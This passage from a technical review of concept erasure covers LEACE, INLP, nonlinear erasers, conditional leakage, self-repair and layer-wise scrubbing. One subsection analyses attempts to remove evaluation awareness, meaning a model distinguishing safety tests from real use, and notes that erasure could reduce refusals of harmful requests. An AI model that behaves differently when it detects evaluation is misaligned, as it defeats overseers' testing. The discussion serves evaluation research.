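| *MUtE* | about the majority rate | 70.2% | Saillenfest |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

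Simai and colleagues tested the erasure with new nonlinear probes and a permutation test, which compares the measured dependence with its value after shuffling the gender labels. Erasure was less complete on other models. On vectors from Llama-3.2-1B, profession accuracy was about 81 per cent, but gender accuracy was still about 63 per cent, roughly nine points above the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender.

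### Small steps that stay near real data

The *MANCE* method comes from a different concern. The vectors that a network produces for real text fill only a thin, curved part of the space, called a manifold, and an edit that pushes a vector out of that region may damage information nobody thought to check. Avitan and colleagues therefore restrict every step:

1. Train a neural-network probe for the concept and find, for each vector, the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest.
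2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and the main directions along which those neighbours vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along them, and move the vector by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The procedure runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and deletes the two directions in which variance differs most. It returns vectors that can be put back into the model they came from, unlike Obliviator, which may change the number of dimensions.

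Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE++ in 119 settings: three concepts in each of 13 language models, and 40 attributes of face images, each with two sets of other attributes to preserve. For the language models, they limited how much the edit could reduce accuracy on a related task. MANCE++ met a limit of one percentage point in 33 of 39 settings, where the probe beat the majority rate by 1.6 points on average. It met a limit of three points in 37 settings, where the average margin rounded to zero. After LEACE, the margin was more than 18 points at either limit. For gender, with a limit of five points, MANCE++ brought the probe within half a point of the majority rate in 12 of the 13 models.

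They credit the manifold for the gain because a version without it left 6 to 10 points of leakage. But that version also used one step size for all vectors instead of limiting each vector's step separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the manifold's contribution.

The measurements probably also overstate how well the method works. The researchers evaluated every round on the test data and reported the one closest to chance within the limit, which favours lucky rounds. They tested with only one type of probe, a network with 128 hidden units and at most 200 training steps. The probe that guides the erasure is a network of the same general type, with 512 hidden units and 800 steps. The test therefore shows only whether a smaller version of the eraser's own probe can find the concept. It is weak evidence about other probes, because in the kernel experiments protection against one type of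 classifier didn't carry over to another.

### What a failed probe can hide

In 2022, a network with one hidden layer could still recover the erased concept after every version of kernelized erasure. Since then, several groups using different methods have reduced the accuracy of newly trained nonlinear probes to within a few points of chance on standard benchmarks, often while keeping most of the accuracy on the main task. An ordinary neural network trained on those erased vectors will probably recover little information about gender.

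Akbari and colleagues ran the most thorough tests. For each result they trained ten probes and reported the most accurate: three neural networks and seven support vector machines, which can draw curved boundaries with a Gaussian kernel. In further checks they tried random forests, which combine many decision trees, and a network with five hidden layers. As erasure progressed, the deep network's accuracy fell to nearly chance even on its own training examples. A flexible network can usually memorise some of its training data, so this suggests that the two groups' vectors were thoroughly mixed. This isn't proof, because a lookup table would still separate the groups. The HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, also relies on the assumption that any dependence is smooth enough to estimate from a sample.

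The same experiments show that a single probe can be misleading. In one, Akbari and colleagues replaced Obliviator's many rounds with one larger encoder, trained in a single stage. Neural-network probes did no better than chance on the encoder's output, but a support vector machine identified gender about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions and trained the neural networks again, they matched the support vector machine. The original vectors still encoded gender, but in a form the networks had trouble learning from.

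A probe that worked before erasure can fail afterwards even though another type of classifier can still recover the concept. In the kernel experiments, a classifier with a sigmoid kernel identified gender more than 99 per cent of the time on the original word vectors. After erasure, it scored 49 per cent, whichever kernel the eraser had used, while a one-layer network still identified gender from the same vectors 97 per cent of the time.

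A probe can score no better than the majority rate even when the concept is still recoverable. The *MANCE* results include an example from the model Gemma-3-12B. After LEACE, the probe's accuracy for gender was 53.9 per cent, exactly the majority rate, but it rose to 60.6 per cent after the researchers deleted two more directions from the same vectors. Deleting directions can't add information about gender, and a network trained on the fuller vectors could have learned to ignore those two directions. The first probe must therefore have missed information that was available to it, and its score alone would have looked like complete erasure.

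## When the concept is correlated with the task

Erasers use labelled examples to learn what to remove, and in real data those labels are often correlated with the task. In the biographies, occupation partly predicts gender, so an eraser fitted to gender labels will also pick up some information about occupation. It may delete information needed for the task and still leave gender detectable among people with the same occupation.

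### Why a gender probe also learns occupation

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can learn to rely on task features even when they don't improve its accuracy. Their proof is for max-margin probes, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if a linear boundary can separate the classes and training runs long enough.

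Take four biographies, each with one number g that depends on gender and one number t that depends on occupation.

| Biography | g | t | g after deletion | t after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Male surgeon | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Female surgeon | 3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Male nurse | −3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.6 |

A probe that uses only g identifies gender with 100 per cent accuracy, and the nearest examples are at distance 1 from its boundary. Giving t half as much weight as g increases that distance to 1.12. Max-margin training therefore produces a probe that also uses occupation, even though this doesn't improve accuracy.

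The general argument is the same. Tilting the boundary by a small angle θ multiplies the contribution of g by cos θ, which reduces it by a fraction of about θ²/2. The tilt also adds t times sin θ, which is roughly proportional to θ, so for small angles the gain is larger than the loss. Occupation has to point toward the correct label only for the examples nearest the boundary, because the others already have larger margins.

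The last two columns show the result of removing this direction with INLP, which repeatedly deletes a probe's direction. Before the deletion, a classifier that used only t could separate nurses from surgeons regardless of gender. Afterwards, t has become 0.8t − 0.4g, so the same classifier depends on gender and can't distinguish the female nurse from the male surgeon. Gender is still present in the other two biographies. A second round of deletion would move all four points to (0, 0).

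Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial training. Under similar assumptions, an encoder that keeps part of the concept can limit the adversary to the same accuracy as one that keeps none of it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin. Training then favours the encoder that keeps part of the concept.

### Removing a concept the classifier never used

The proofs assume a frozen representation in which task and concept features occupy separate coordinates. Kumar and colleagues dropped these assumptions in their experiments. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so learning the concept would not help with the task. A good removal method should leave such a "clean" classifier unchanged.

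They used four tasks:

- Deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words as the concept.
- Deciding whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept.
- Predicting a tweet's sentiment, with the author's race as the concept.
- Deciding whether a synthetic sentence contains a number word, with sentence length as the concept.

The experiments also varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the data given to INLP. On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation above zero. On both tweet tasks, accuracy fell below 60 per cent. On the synthetic task, it fell to 50 per cent even without correlation, though stronger correlation made it fall sooner.

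Stopping INLP when task accuracy starts to drop is a common precaution, but it did not solve the problem. In the synthetic data with 80 per cent agreement, accuracy dropped at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, so INLP had made a clean classifier depend on the concept. The classifier was frozen throughout, and retraining it might have undone some of this effect.

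Performance dropped even though the classifier had never used the concept. Such a drop therefore should not be read as evidence that a model relies on a concept, because it can also come from correlated task features or from the arbitrary directions that INLP deletes.

Adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate dependence on negation words, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. When Kumar and colleagues started with a contradiction classifier that did not depend on negation, adversarial training made it do so.

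They measured dependence with a spuriousness score. It uses only the minority examples, those in which the usual association between task and concept fails, such as male nurses and female surgeons:

ψ = |1 − (classifier's accuracy on the minority) / (clean classifier's accuracy on the minority)|.

If a clean classifier gets 80 per cent of these examples right and the classifier under test gets 60 per cent, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, where the researchers could change the concept directly and measure the effect, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that measurement. But a classifier that has lost all task information and guesses at random would score 0.375 in the example above without using the concept, so the score is easier to interpret alongside accuracy on the majority.

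### Equal averages force a leak

LEACE equalises the average representations of the two groups without training a probe, but those averages differ partly because the groups do different jobs. He et al. proved that no linear eraser can avoid the conflict this creates.

Suppose 80 per cent of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20 per cent of the men are, and everyone else is a surgeon. A linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, whatever their gender. Women then average 0.8 and men 0.2. In general, the two averages differ by

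β(s₁ − s₀),

where β is the difference in the share of nurses, here 0.6, and s₁ and s₀ are the average scores of nurses and surgeons. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, s₁ must equal s₀, and the score is useless for telling the professions apart on average. A linearly guarded representation that keeps a linear task signal must therefore let the average score depend on gender within at least one profession. This is conditional leakage: information about the concept that remains among examples with the same task label.

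If the eraser keeps the gap of 1 between nurses and surgeons of the same gender, it has to lower women's scores by 0.6 relative to men's. Centred on 0.5, the averages become:

| | Nurses | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Men | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Men and women now both average 0.5. But among nurses, men score 0.6 higher than women, so anyone who knows a person's profession can use the score to infer their gender. Previously, the score revealed nothing about gender beyond what the profession already did.

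Erasure also makes the score worse at distinguishing nurses from surgeons. Most nurse-surgeon pairs consist of a female nurse and a male surgeon, and the gap between their scores shrinks from 1 to 0.4. With equal numbers of women and men, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score's AUROC for profession falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

No linearly guarded representation can therefore pass Kumar and colleagues' sanity check when the task and concept are associated. A clean score like the one above has different averages for women and men, so the eraser has to change it.

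The conflict remains with nonlinear erasure. He and colleagues also show that if a representation is fully independent of the concept but still informative about an associated task, it must reveal information about the concept among examples with the same task label. This result also applies to the perfect erasers of the previous section.

Independence can hide a concept completely until someone learns the task label. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and let the erased representation be

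E = W XOR Z,

which is 1 when W and Z differ and 0 when they agree. E is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so no probe that sees only E can beat chance. But if W is 0, E equals Z, and if W is 1, E is the opposite of Z. Anyone who knows W can recover Z every time. In this example E alone is useless for predicting W, and there is no association between W and Z, so conditional leakage can occur even where the theorem doesn't force it.

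### Protecting the task, or erasing within it

One way to limit the damage is to protect the task explicitly. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) do this in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* with SPLINCE, which an early version called SPLICE. It imposes two conditions on the erased vectors r(X):

Cov(r(X), Z) = 0 and Cov(r(X), W) = Cov(X, W).

SPLINCE removes the representation's covariance with the concept and preserves its covariance with the task label. Among the projections that do both, it moves the vectors least. No projection can do both if the task and the concept covary with the representation along the same line.

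SPLINCE deletes the same directions as LEACE and differs only in the subspace it projects onto. An invertible linear map converts one method's output into the other's, so a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions from either. The choice of method matters when the classifier is frozen or training penalises large weights.

Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case on the last layer of Llama models, trying to remove occupational stereotypes while keeping factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase on the stereotype scale multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59 before erasure, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLINCE. A one-unit increase on the factual scale multiplied the odds by 15.71 before erasure, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore kept the factual signal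 but made it much stronger than it was originally. SPLINCE also sometimes failed in middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

Since SPLINCE keeps the task signal and enforces linear guardedness, it has to leak the concept within task groups whenever the two are associated. He and colleagues change the target instead. They split the covariance between any representation E and the concept into parts:

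Cov(E, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(M₁ − M₀).

Here q is the share of examples with W = 1, and c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the representation and the concept within each task group. ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of each group that have the concept, and M₀ and M₁ are the groups' average representations. The last term is nonzero only because the task and concept are associated. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. Task-conditional LEACE removes c₀ and c₁ but leaves the last term unchanged, so in the example nurses would stay at 1 and surgeons at 0.

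It does this with one fixed linear edit, which removes at most two dimensions when the task and the concept are both yes-or-no. Fitting the edit requires examples labelled for both, but it can then be applied to unlabelled examples. The drawback is that gender remains predictable to the extent that the profession reveals it.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested the conflict on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, a sign that the patient has been treated. Pneumothorax appeared in 88 per cent of the images with a tube and 11 per cent of those without, so β was about 0.77. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The table gives AUROC on new patients.

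| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, across all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear probe | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row is the conditional AUROC. It compares images with and without a tube only when they have the same diagnosis, and the attacker knows the diagnosis.

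LEACE passed both of the usual audits even though the representations still disclosed more about the tube than the diagnosis does. Within each diagnosis, an attacker reached an AUROC of 0.771. In the first audit, a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5, as it must on the data used to fit the eraser. The second audit compares an attack across all images with guessing from the task label alone. Guessing "tube" whenever there is a pneumothorax gives an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886, and the attack reached only 0.804.

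The second audit does not detect this because it compares pairs of images, one with a tube and one without, and about 80 per cent of those pairs have different diagnoses. LEACE made those pairs harder to rank, which lowered the overall figure even though most of the leakage within each diagnosis remained. The audit would also show more leakage for task-conditional LEACE than for LEACE, although the two leak about equally within a diagnosis.

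As the theory predicts, the linear task probe was damaged most on pneumothorax images with a tube. Its AUROC for distinguishing them from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube dropped from 0.949 to 0.614. For pneumothorax images without a tube, it dropped only from 0.886 to 0.808. With task-conditional LEACE, these figures recovered to 0.887 and 0.854, respectively. The second improvement matters because a classifier can use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis, and that shortcut can't explain better performance on images without a tube.

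Most of the 0.771 comes from sources other than the conflict between equal averages and the task. A logistic attacker reached only 0.606 within diagnoses, so much of the leakage was nonlinear, which neither eraser is designed to remove. Some of the linear leakage came from fitting on a limited sample. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same images it was meant to protect, logistic attackers scored 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. Task-conditional LEACE lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. Equal averages therefore caused only a little leakage, but the loss in linear task probe performance was large. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so the estimates for that group are uncertain.

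Weber and colleagues proposed a defence for medical representations that regresses them on the protected attribute and subtracts the fitted part. For a yes-or-no attribute, the formula is the same as in the variant of *LEACE* that uses the true label of every example. In tests by He and colleagues, this defence made the attribute easier to recover, raising a nonlinear attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 with RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 with another medical network. The nurse example shows how this happens. Subtracting each gender's average from a score that depends only on profession creates a gap of 0.6 between male and female nurses.

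### Faces

To find out how common the problem is, He and colleagues used photographs of celebrities labelled with attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, one as the task and one as the concept, on four general-purpose image networks. After LEACE, the same erased vectors gave three very different results for the concept:

- A linear probe tested on the data used to fit the eraser had an AUROC of 0.5.
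- A linear probe tested on new people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network.
- A nonlinear probe tested on new people averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

The conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, so knowing the task label made little difference on average. Most of the concept-task pairs were only weakly associated, and the main failure was that nonlinear probes could still find the concept. Erasing the concept conflicted with the task mainly in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. In those pairs, task-conditional LEACE avoided about two thirds of the linear task loss that comes from comparing examples with different concept values. Its advantage across all 85 pairs did not pass the statistical test fixed in advance.

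That loss can be predicted with a formula based on β and on how well the original vectors separate the task labels within each concept group. The formula's average error was about 0.003 AUROC, though on the X-rays it predicted a loss of 0.146 when the measured loss was 0.128. A team can therefore estimate how much LEACE will lower a linear classifier's AUROC before erasing anything.

### The same conflict in fairness

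Fairness researchers already knew a version of this result. Independence, also called demographic parity when it concerns decisions, requires a prediction to have the same distribution in every group. Separation, also called equalized odds, requires this only among people with the same true outcome. If the outcome is more common in one group, an informative prediction can't satisfy both. Guarding a representation overall corresponds to independence, and guarding it within task groups corresponds to separation.

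Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out what independence costs in accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate r in both groups, whose true rates of positive outcomes are b₀ and b₁. Each wrong prediction moves a group's rate away from the truth by at most one person's share, so the group's error rate is at least the distance between r and its true rate. Adding the two gives

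error₀ + error₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

For the X-rays, the right-hand side is 0.77. A pneumothorax detector that flagged patients with and without tubes equally often would have to be wrong for at least 38 per cent of one group. LEACE imposes only equal averages, not equal decision rates, which is why the nonlinear task probe lost so little.

The bound doesn't account for all the accuracy lost to erasure in practice. Zhao and Gordon used an adversary to hide gender from a classifier that predicts income from US census data, where 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women had high incomes. With the adversary at a weight of 5, the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 18.9 to 3.2 percentage points, and the overall error rose from 15.7 to 16.6 per cent. Raising the weight to 50 narrowed the gap only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but increased the error to 20.1 per cent.

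*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) uses equalized odds and equal error rates because they allow a perfect predictor even when the groups' outcomes differ. But conditioning on the outcome is only as fair as the outcome label. If the label records past hiring decisions that favoured men, erasing gender within each label leaves that bias in place. The case for conditioning is much stronger when the label is a diagnosis that doctors are supposed to use.

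### Evaluation awareness and harmfulness

The same problem probably affects attempts to remove evaluation awareness from language models, although this is an inference, since neither Kumar and colleagues nor He and colleagues studied it. Safety tests contain many harmful requests, whereas ordinary use contains few. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 test prompts, 80 per cent of them harmful, and 1,000 prompts from ordinary use, 5 per cent of them harmful. A classifier that used only harmfulness would then distinguish the two sets with an AUROC of 0.875.

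A probe trained on these prompts would partly detect harm. Deleting its direction could make the model worse at recognising harmful requests, so that it refuses fewer of them. The evaluator might mistake this damage for evidence that the model behaves worse when it doesn't detect a test. Meanwhile, the model might still distinguish tests from real requests among the harmful prompts, which matter most.

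*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises a related concern about steering, which adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. A direction for evaluation awareness may overlap with one for refusal, so if steering changes both awareness and safety behaviour, that result alone can't show whether the change in awareness caused the change in behaviour.

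Holding harmfulness fixed helps separate it from evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) does this by using only harmful requests in its steering experiments. It also distinguishes awareness of a safety test from ordinary safety reasoning. A model that deliberates about refusing counts as aware only if it explicitly recognises that the user is testing its refusals.

An evaluator who wants to erase awareness could also collect harmful and harmless prompts from both tests and real requests, then fit the eraser within each level of harmfulness. But it is hard to find enough real harmful requests. The example has only 50, and He and colleagues got a poor estimate in 768 dimensions from roughly 100 images of tubes without pneumothorax. Large language models use several thousand dimensions.

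## Erasing inside a running network

Most of the edited vectors so far went straight to a probe or a classifier. Editing a model partway through its computation is harder, because the edited vector becomes the input to all the remaining layers. Those layers can bring the concept back or hide the effect of removing it.

### How a concept gets around an edit

Suppose a model processes the biography "She trained in Leeds and has run a cardiac ward since 2009", and a researcher uses LEACE to erase gender from the vector for "ward" after layer 6. Gender can return to that vector as follows.

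1. Attention in layer 7 combines information from "ward" and the tokens before it. Nobody edited the vector for "She", so it still contains gender, and attention can copy it across.
2. The MLP in layer 7 can turn a difference in spread, which LEACE leaves in place, into a difference in means. Suppose one normally distributed coordinate averages 0 in both groups but has a standard deviation of 1 for men and 2 for women. A unit that turns negative values into zero then outputs 0.40 on average for men and 0.80 for women.
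3. The layer adds both results to the residual stream, possibly along the same direction that the eraser cleared.
4. Layers 8 and above repeat these steps. They can also infer gender from proxies, such as the occupation.

Editing every token doesn't necessarily prevent this, especially if the researcher fits the eraser to the average of a text's tokens. Suppose gender appears as +1 in the first token and −1 in the second for women, with the signs reversed for men. The average is 0 for everyone, so the eraser removes nothing. But if attention then weights the two tokens by 0.75 and 0.25, the result is +0.5 for women and −0.5 for men.

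*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for this kind of recovery in BERT. It used INLP to remove part-of-speech information at one layer, then trained new probes on the later layers. These probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual after removal at any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points less accurate after removal at higher layers. One likely reason for the recovery is that INLP leaves most of the information about the word's identity, from which later layers can work out its part of speech. When the experiment hid the word from BERT and removed part-of-speech information at the second layer, later probes were only 33 to 42 per cent accurate, compared with about 32 per cent for always guessing the most common part of speech.

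### A property that came back after one layer

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied erasure in AION-1, a transformer that takes an image of a galaxy and its brightness in several colours. A small network added to the model uses its output to predict redshift, the stretching of the galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates its distance. They erased the concept of spatial extent, measured by how much of the galaxy's light falls outside a narrow circle at its centre.

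They applied LEACE to the output of the first of the model's twelve blocks (layers) and let the other eleven run as usual. The table gives the R² of linear probes for spatial extent. R² is the share of the variation in spatial extent that a probe can predict, so a probe with an R² of 0 does no better than always predicting the average.

| Point in the network | No erasure | After erasure at block 1 |
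|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

A single attention step made spatial extent almost as easy to predict as before the edit. But at the end of the encoder, the R² of a linear probe for redshift was still 0.054 lower than without the edit, compared with 0.011 lower for a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The drop had been 0.105 immediately after the edit, so later blocks recovered only about half of it. The form spatial extent took after block 2 therefore didn't fully replace what the eraser had removed.

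Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average of each galaxy's 585 token vectors and then applied it to every token. This does not guarantee that the property is erased from individual tokens, so attention may have recovered information that the averaging had hidden, as in the example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The researchers do not claim that block 2 recomputed the property.

They also tried removing a component instead of a direction. An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Head 1 of block 1 encoded spatial extent best among the block's twelve heads, with an R² of 0.767. Setting its output to zero lowered the R² of the redshift prediction by only 0.0005, from 0.931. Replacing its output with that from a galaxy of similar redshift but very different extent also had almost no effect.

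The model does use spatial extent, although this result alone could suggest otherwise. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered the R² for redshift to 0.556, and the drop was largest for the most extended galaxies. Head 1 is dispensable because the other heads also encode spatial extent. A probe for it on those eleven heads together had an R² of 0.771. Head 3 mattered most for redshift, though it was the worst of the twelve at encoding spatial extent. Removing it lowered the R² for redshift by 0.052.

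### One direction or ten

Looped transformers run the same layers several times, so researchers can delete a concept in one pass and see whether the next pass restores it. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) did this with Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. They estimated a direction for each concept from how small changes in the model's vectors affect later vectors. They tested the deletions on questions the model had answered correctly.

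Deleting the direction of a concept in the question during the second loop changed none of the 42 answers. Deleting it in the second, third and fourth loops left 71 per cent correct. Deleting ten directions in the second loop alone left 6 of the 42 answers (14 per cent) correct, while deleting ten random directions left at least 87 per cent correct.

A related experiment shows the restoration from loop to loop. Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another in the middle of a question, such as one country for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 38 per cent of trials when they made the swap in all three later loops, but in only 21 per cent when they made it in the second loop alone. In the failures, the new answer typically ranked 7th among the model's candidate tokens after the second loop and 44th after the fourth, by which time the original answer was back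 in first place.

Deleting ten directions instead of one removed much more than a single concept, because the researchers chose the ten concept directions that best reconstructed each vector. The result shows that the later loops can't restore everything, but not how many directions a single concept occupies. It also makes the perfect score after deleting one direction hard to interpret, since the second loop clearly contained information that the answers needed.

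A second model, Huginn, receives its input again on each of sixteen passes. When the researchers deleted ten directions in the last group of passes they edited, none of 28 answers were correct. The same deletion one group earlier left 27 correct. When they switched the repeated input to a different question partway through, the answer changed to fit the new question in all 30 tests. Huginn therefore keeps recomputing the content from its input, so an early deletion soon loses its effect. An ordinary transformer doesn't receive its input again, although its residual stream may still contain much of the original token.

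### Self-repair

For several years, researchers who removed components had been finding less damage than they expected. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 Small chooses between two names to complete a sentence. When they removed the attention heads that normally copy the right name, other heads began copying it. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that they resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

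McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual-recall prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit (the score) of the model's preferred answer, with the total effect, which is how much that logit changes once all later layers have responded to the replacement. If a layer adds 0.5 to the logit and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later layers have made up for the other 0.3.

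In the middle layers, such responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues identified two mechanisms. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than usual, which they named the Hydra effect. Some later MLPs, which normally reduce the preferred answer's logit, also reduced it less when it was already lower.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single heads, several model families and ordinary training text. Self-repair occurred widely but was incomplete and very uneven. The network might compensate almost fully for removing a head on one token and not at all for removing the same head on another, and sometimes the removal improved the output.

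They also found a mechanism that involves no reaction from any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so everything left in it gets scaled up. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of that, and the length falls by about 2 per cent. The logit changes by

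0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21,

which is less than half the expected loss. By a rough estimate, this rescaling made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Much of the rest came from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

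Only some of these mechanisms involve a second source of the missing information. A backup head that copies the right name must have access to that name, but rescaling and reduced cancellation can keep the output nearly unchanged without restoring any information. A small change in output therefore doesn't show that the concept survived.

### How large was the intervention?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what researchers call self-repair is a fixed response whose size depends on the intervention. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict.

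They express every intervention on such a neuron as a dose. If the neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its opposite, then setting it to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to zero, a standard way to remove a neuron, gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value for "false" instead of removing the difference. If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −10.

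For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component works against the neuron. With a baseline of 0 and a γ of −1, it contributes −1 in the intact model, 0 when the difference is gone and +1 after a full swap. A researcher who tested only the intact model and the swap would think that a backup component had switched on, though its rule never changed.

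The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81 components tested, and 52 of those worked against the neuron. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at doses in between. This is good evidence that a fixed relationship can look like repair, and may explain why measured self-repair varies so much between prompts. But the tests covered only one kind of question, and the researchers had chosen components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words related to truth. Seven of ten heads tested in the GPT-2 Small name task also fitted the pattern.

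Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response examined, compared with the earlier estimate of 30 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because deleting a head often shortens the final vector, while swapping a neuron's value doesn't have to.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in the model Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve earlier text were removed one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copied words nearly stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must have been responding to changes that reached them by other paths.

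The dose argument concerns how the output changes, so it doesn't explain why a probe could detect spatial extent again in AION-1.

### Erasing at every layer

If later layers restore a concept, an obvious response is to erase it again after each layer. *LEACE* introduced this procedure and called it concept scrubbing. INLP deletes so many directions that using it at several layers reduces the output to gibberish.

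The order of fitting matters. An eraser at layer 1 changes the vectors that reach layer 2, so an eraser fitted to layer 2 of the original model may miss part of the concept. The procedure therefore works upwards:

1. Fit an eraser to the vectors entering the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

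Storing the intermediate vectors took up to 500 gigabytes in the paper's experiments. Recomputing them avoids this storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers. Once fitted, the erasers add little computation when the model runs.

*LEACE* used scrubbing to remove parts of speech from several language models and measured how well they still predicted text. The table shows the average number of bits needed to encode each byte, so lower is better. The control deleted the same number of random directions. The last column is for a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

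| Model | No erasure | Random directions | Parts of speech | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The paper takes these results as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on parts of speech. They probably do, but the two larger Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores the context. Losing grammatical information alone shouldn't cause that, because a model without it could still predict from token frequencies. Some of the damage must come from giving the layers vectors unlike any they received in training. The choice of eraser also matters, as it did with INLP and LEACE in BERT. SAL, an older eraser, raised the figure for Pythia 12B to 4.69.

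Scrubbing a narrower concept can harm a model's performance much less. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, scrubbed the speaker's gender from two speech-recognition models. On audiobook recordings, the share of words that Wav2Vec2 got wrong rose only from 2.76 to 2.77 per cent. HuBERT's share rose from 2.07 to 2.90 per cent, which is still low but is a 40 per cent increase in errors.

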